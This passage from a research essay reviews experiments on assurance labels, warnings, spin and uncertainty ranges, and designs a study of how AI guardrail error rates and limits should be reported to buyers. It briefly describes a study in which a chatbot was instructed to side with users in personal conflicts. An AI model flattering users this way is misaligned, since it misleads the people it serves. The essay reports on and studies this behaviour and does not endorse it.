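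In that experiment, the descriptions of unlabelled systems said that they had not received a certification label, so part of the gap may be suspicion of the unlabelled system rather than trust in the labelled one. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. If the same happens with guardrails, a developer who publishes measured error rates but has no badge could lose customers to one who displays only a badge.

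### An experiment in which the labels stated their limits

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser with no quality assurance, a second had an AI certified by an outside body, a third had an AI verified by a mathematical proof, and a fourth had a human adviser.

Both assurance texts about the AI, named FinBot, stated what the assurance did not cover. The certification text said that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the proof text said that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. The experiment therefore comes closer than the others to testing a qualified safety claim.

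Neither text clearly raised trust. People with the verified adviser invested an average of €56,020, compared with €51,673 for the adviser with no assurance, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval: about €3,200 less to about €12,000 more). People did feel they understood the adviser better when the AI was verified, with ratings rising from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale.

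Every participant who read about an assurance also read its limit, so this result has two possible explanations. The assurance may have reassured readers without affecting their decisions, or it may have raised their trust and the limit may have lowered it again, which would mean that readers used both. Testing a version without the limit would distinguish these explanations. The higher rating for understanding may also be justified, since those participants had learned something about the adviser.

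People's sense of understanding may affect their trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about an AI's behaviour with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised both perceived understanding and trust, and people whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to trust more. The study did not vary understanding independently, so it cannot show that one caused the other. A well-written scope statement could similarly raise both in a reader who has misread the result.

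Participants in the investment experiment reacted much more strongly to performance. After making their decision, they learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Their trust differed substantially between these two outcomes, whatever assurance they had read about.

### Warnings that change ratings more than decisions

A warning about an AI system is somewhat like a scope statement, because it tells people when not to rely on the system. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had instructions to take their side. Above the chat was one of three banners, or none:

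- The basic banner identified the chatbot as AI.
- The explicit banner added that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong".
- The longest banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.11, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would rate the chatbot lower than someone who did not about 53% of the time. The researchers found no clear change in how far participants thought they were in the right, or in their willingness to repair the relationship.

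Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence. Their results on repairing the relationship support this, since the 95% interval for the longest banner rules out an improvement of more than 0.09. The results on participants' belief that they were in the right are less conclusive. The longest banner lowered this belief by 0.09 and trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, but only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The interval for the belief extends to a drop of 0.20, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

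Researchers have suggested that general warnings may fail because people don't feel the warnings apply to them. A guardrail developer can give a more specific warning, such as "we did not test Spanish". A buyer with Spanish-speaking customers has an obvious reason to pay attention to that, but no experiment has yet shown that such buyers do.

A disclosure that lowers trust can still be useful. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) gave 40 people news stories with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed notice. Readers checked the sources more often with either notice than with none, and most often with the detailed one. The sample is small, but the result suggests measuring what readers do after a disclosure as well as how much they trust the text. A developer might worry that reporting a guardrail's limits will reduce a buyer's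 trust, but a buyer who responds by asking for the missing test has used the report well.

### Accurate figures with a favourable slant

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that is more optimistic than the results justify, as Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*. An author can do this without giving a false figure, for example by emphasising a favourable secondary result when the main one was disappointing. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart-disease trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the full texts.

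In a 2014 randomised trial, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave clinicians abstracts of cancer trials with disappointing main results, either with spin or rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the versions with spin judged the treatments more beneficial. These were trained readers, so expertise alone may not protect a buyer from a selective guardrail claim. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that clinicians and policymakers often rely heavily on abstracts and conclusions because reading whole papers takes too long. Buyers who read only a product page also rely on a summary.

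The claim "blocks 95%" can be accurate and still mislead if the guardrail also blocks many harmless prompts. Its positive wording may also influence readers. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more highly when it was labeled 75% lean instead of 25% fat, but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. This suggests that wording matters most to buyers who have not yet tried a guardrail on their own traffic.

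### Whether ranges and bounds reduce trust

Developers may hesitate to publish an upper bound because they expect it to make them look unsure, but the evidence on official statistics is mostly reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that described uncertainty to readers in words or as a numerical range. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust, and people's prior beliefs about contested subjects such as immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

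*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which 10,519 people saw COVID-19 figures with or without a range. The range may have made the figures seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. If the same holds when a developer reports a range, readers would trust the number somewhat less, with little or no damage to the company's reputation.

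People can react in opposite ways to the same statement of uncertainty, and an average can hide this. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which people read about environmental health risks that officials had given as ranges. Between 25% and 49% took the range as a sign of honesty or competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more education generally wanted to see it.

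### Whether readers understand a confidence bound

Readers may accept an interval without knowing what it means. In the best-known study of this, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) gave 562 Dutch students and researchers a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and six false statements about it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of such studies, reports that only about 2% of participants rejected all six statements and that experience made no meaningful difference. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* reports that participants accepted three of the six on average.

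Guessing would produce almost exactly this result. People who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average, and 1.6% would reject all six. The result is therefore good evidence that participants didn't know the right answers, but weak evidence that they shared a particular misunderstanding.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, also argue that the questionnaire's design may have produced the result. They repeated the study with two correct statements added, to compare how often people accepted correct and incorrect ones. Other critics suggested that participants had read some statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reply that nothing in the data supports this and that the alternative readings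 do not help anyone locate the true value.

This dispute is about what confidence means, and a guardrail buyer can get that wrong and still make a sound decision. A buyer who thinks there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 0.57% has misread the bound, but would still be right to reject the guardrail for a use that tolerates only 0.1%. Applying the bound to untested languages or repeated attempts is a much more serious mistake. The Dutch questionnaire did not cover such mistakes, so a guardrail experiment needs its own questions.

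In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), almost all lay participants understood the accuracy or error rate of an AI that sorts things into categories, but many struggled with the margin of error of an AI that predicts a quantity, such as a house price. This suggests that most buyers would understand a miss rate and fewer would understand its bound, though a margin of error on a predicted price differs from a confidence bound on an error rate.

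### What a second error rate adds

A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For a guardrail, these correspond to the share of harmful prompts it blocks and the share of harmless prompts it allows. Working out how many positive test results are false also requires knowing how common the illness is, just as working out how many blocks are mistaken requires knowing how common harmful prompts are.

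Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that more people reach the right answer when they get natural frequencies instead of percentages. Natural frequencies are counts that all start from one realistic population. For a guardrail, an example is "of 10,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the guardrail blocks 95 of the attacks and 990 harmless messages".

"Misses 5 in 100 harmful prompts and blocks 10 in 100 harmless ones" is not a natural-frequency statement, though it may look like one, because it starts from two separate groups of 100 and leaves out how common attacks are. Readers might therefore assume that most of the guardrail's blocks are correct. A developer who does not know the buyer's traffic cannot supply natural frequencies. The buyer would have to add an estimate of how many messages are attacks, or the developer could provide examples for several attack rates.

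### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many of these experiments ask people how much they trust something, but people's answers do not always match their behaviour. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) reported such a mismatch among their participants in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people, split into three groups, worked with an AI whose stated confidence was too low, about right or too high. Group assignment accounted for 23% of the variation in how often people adopted the AI's advice. It accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their trust ratings, and that effect was not statistically significant. An experimenter who relied only on the ratings would have concluded that stated confidence hardly mattered.

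Trust ratings carry some information about how people act on advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people relied on wrong AI advice more when their trust was high and rejected right advice more when it was low. The correlation with trust was moderate to strong for the first behaviour and strong for the second, but both correlations are between averages at each trust level, and individuals vary more than those averages. An experiment on guardrail reports therefore needs to measure decisions as well as ratings.

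### Predictions for four ways of reporting one result

Suppose a guardrail misses 5 of 100 harmful prompts and blocks 10 of 100 harmless ones. The exact 95% upper bounds are 10.2% and 16.4%. A developer could report these results in at least four ways. The right-hand column contains predictions, not findings.

| What the reader sees | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "Blocks 95% of harmful prompts." | The most readers approve the guardrail. Few ask about harmless prompts. |
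| "Misses 5 in 100 harmful prompts." | Slightly fewer approve it, and more expect some attacks to succeed. Few ask about harmless prompts. |
| "Misses 5 in 100 harmful prompts and blocks 10 in 100 harmless ones." | Far fewer approve it for uses where wrong blocks are costly. Many still expect most blocks to be correct. |
| The same sentence, then: "The 95% upper bounds are 10.2% and 16.4%. We sent each prompt once, in English. We did not test other languages or repeated attempts." | Fewer approve it for untested uses. Trust in the figures falls slightly, and trust in the developer hardly changes. Readers feel better informed, including those who misread the bounds. |

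The prediction about the over-blocking rate is the most likely to hold, because readers cannot weigh over-blocking if they don't know about it. The beef experiment supports the prediction that readers judge "blocks 95%" and "misses 5 in 100" differently, but the effect may be small among professional buyers who can easily convert one into the other. The prediction that scope statements reduce approval for untested uses is the least certain, because it assumes that readers respond better to a specific limit than people did to the general chatbot warnings.

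Some readers may also mistake the upper bound for the best estimate and conclude that the guardrail misses 10.2% of attacks. This errs on the side of caution, but it could lead a buyer to prefer a worse guardrail whose developer published no bound.

### An experiment to test the predictions

The experiment would need seven versions, because four would not be enough to explain the results. "Blocks 95%" and "misses 5 in 100" differ in both tone and the use of a percentage, so the experiment should also include "misses 5%". The longest version adds both bounds and a scope statement, so two more versions should each add only one of them. The experimenters should also choose a guardrail that catches something other than 95% of attacks, so that readers don't confuse the catch rate with the confidence level.

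Researchers would randomly give each participant one version and ask whether four buyers should use the guardrail on the strength of the test. With the figures from the example, the buyers could be:

| Buyer's requirement | Does the test support using the guardrail? |
|---|---|
| Single English prompts, at most 15% missed and 20% wrongly blocked | Yes, because both upper bounds are within the limits |
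| Single English prompts, at most 7% missed | No, because the upper bound is 10.2% |
| Single English prompts, at most 5% wrongly blocked | No, because the guardrail wrongly blocked 10% |
| At most 15% missed, counting attackers who keep trying | No, because nobody tested repeated attempts |

The test determines the right answers, whichever version a participant reads, so researchers can compare all seven groups directly. The participants should include people who choose or approve software for their employers, since members of the public rarely buy guardrails. Paying for correct answers would encourage careful reading.

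The main outcome would be the share of participants who approve the guardrail for each buyer. Researchers should also record:

- how many of 1,000 similar attacks participants expect to get through
- the highest miss rate they think the test leaves possible
- whether they open the full report or ask for another test
- how much they trust the figures and, separately, the developer
- how well they feel they understand the result

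Stated limits could correct overconfidence, reduce trust in sound results, or reassure readers without changing their conclusions. Comparing the longest version with the one that gives both error rates and no limits would distinguish these effects:

| Effect of stating limits | Approval for the first buyer | Approval for the buyers with the 7% limit and the persistent attackers | Trust and sense of understanding |
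|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects overconfidence | Little change | Falls | May rise or fall |
| Reduces trust in sound results | Falls | Falls by a similar amount | Trust falls |
| Reassures without changing conclusions | Little change | Little change | Rises |

There is little evidence that reporting limits badly damages trust, at least when they are given as numerical ranges. The effect was slight even in a survey of more than 10,000 people. A more serious concern is that limits may reassure readers without affecting their decisions, since people in the investment experiment felt better informed but did not act differently. The main reason to publish limits is to correct overconfidence, but this benefit has the least direct evidence. Reactions may also depend on statistical training, so researchers should report results separately for people with and without it.

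Another experiment could present the headline first and the details later, as buyers usually see them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) used a similar design with an AI lie detector. Some participants learned how accurate the AI was before submitting their final guesses, and the researchers counted how often people changed their guesses. Guardrail researchers could show everyone "blocks 95%", record each person's decision, then reveal the rest of the report and count how many change their minds.

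Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each banner to detect differences of 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, the experiment's seven versions would require 4,900 people, though about 390 per version would be enough to detect a drop in approval from 60% to 50% with 80% power. To conclude that limits merely reassure, researchers would need to decide beforehand the smallest change in approval that matters and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.
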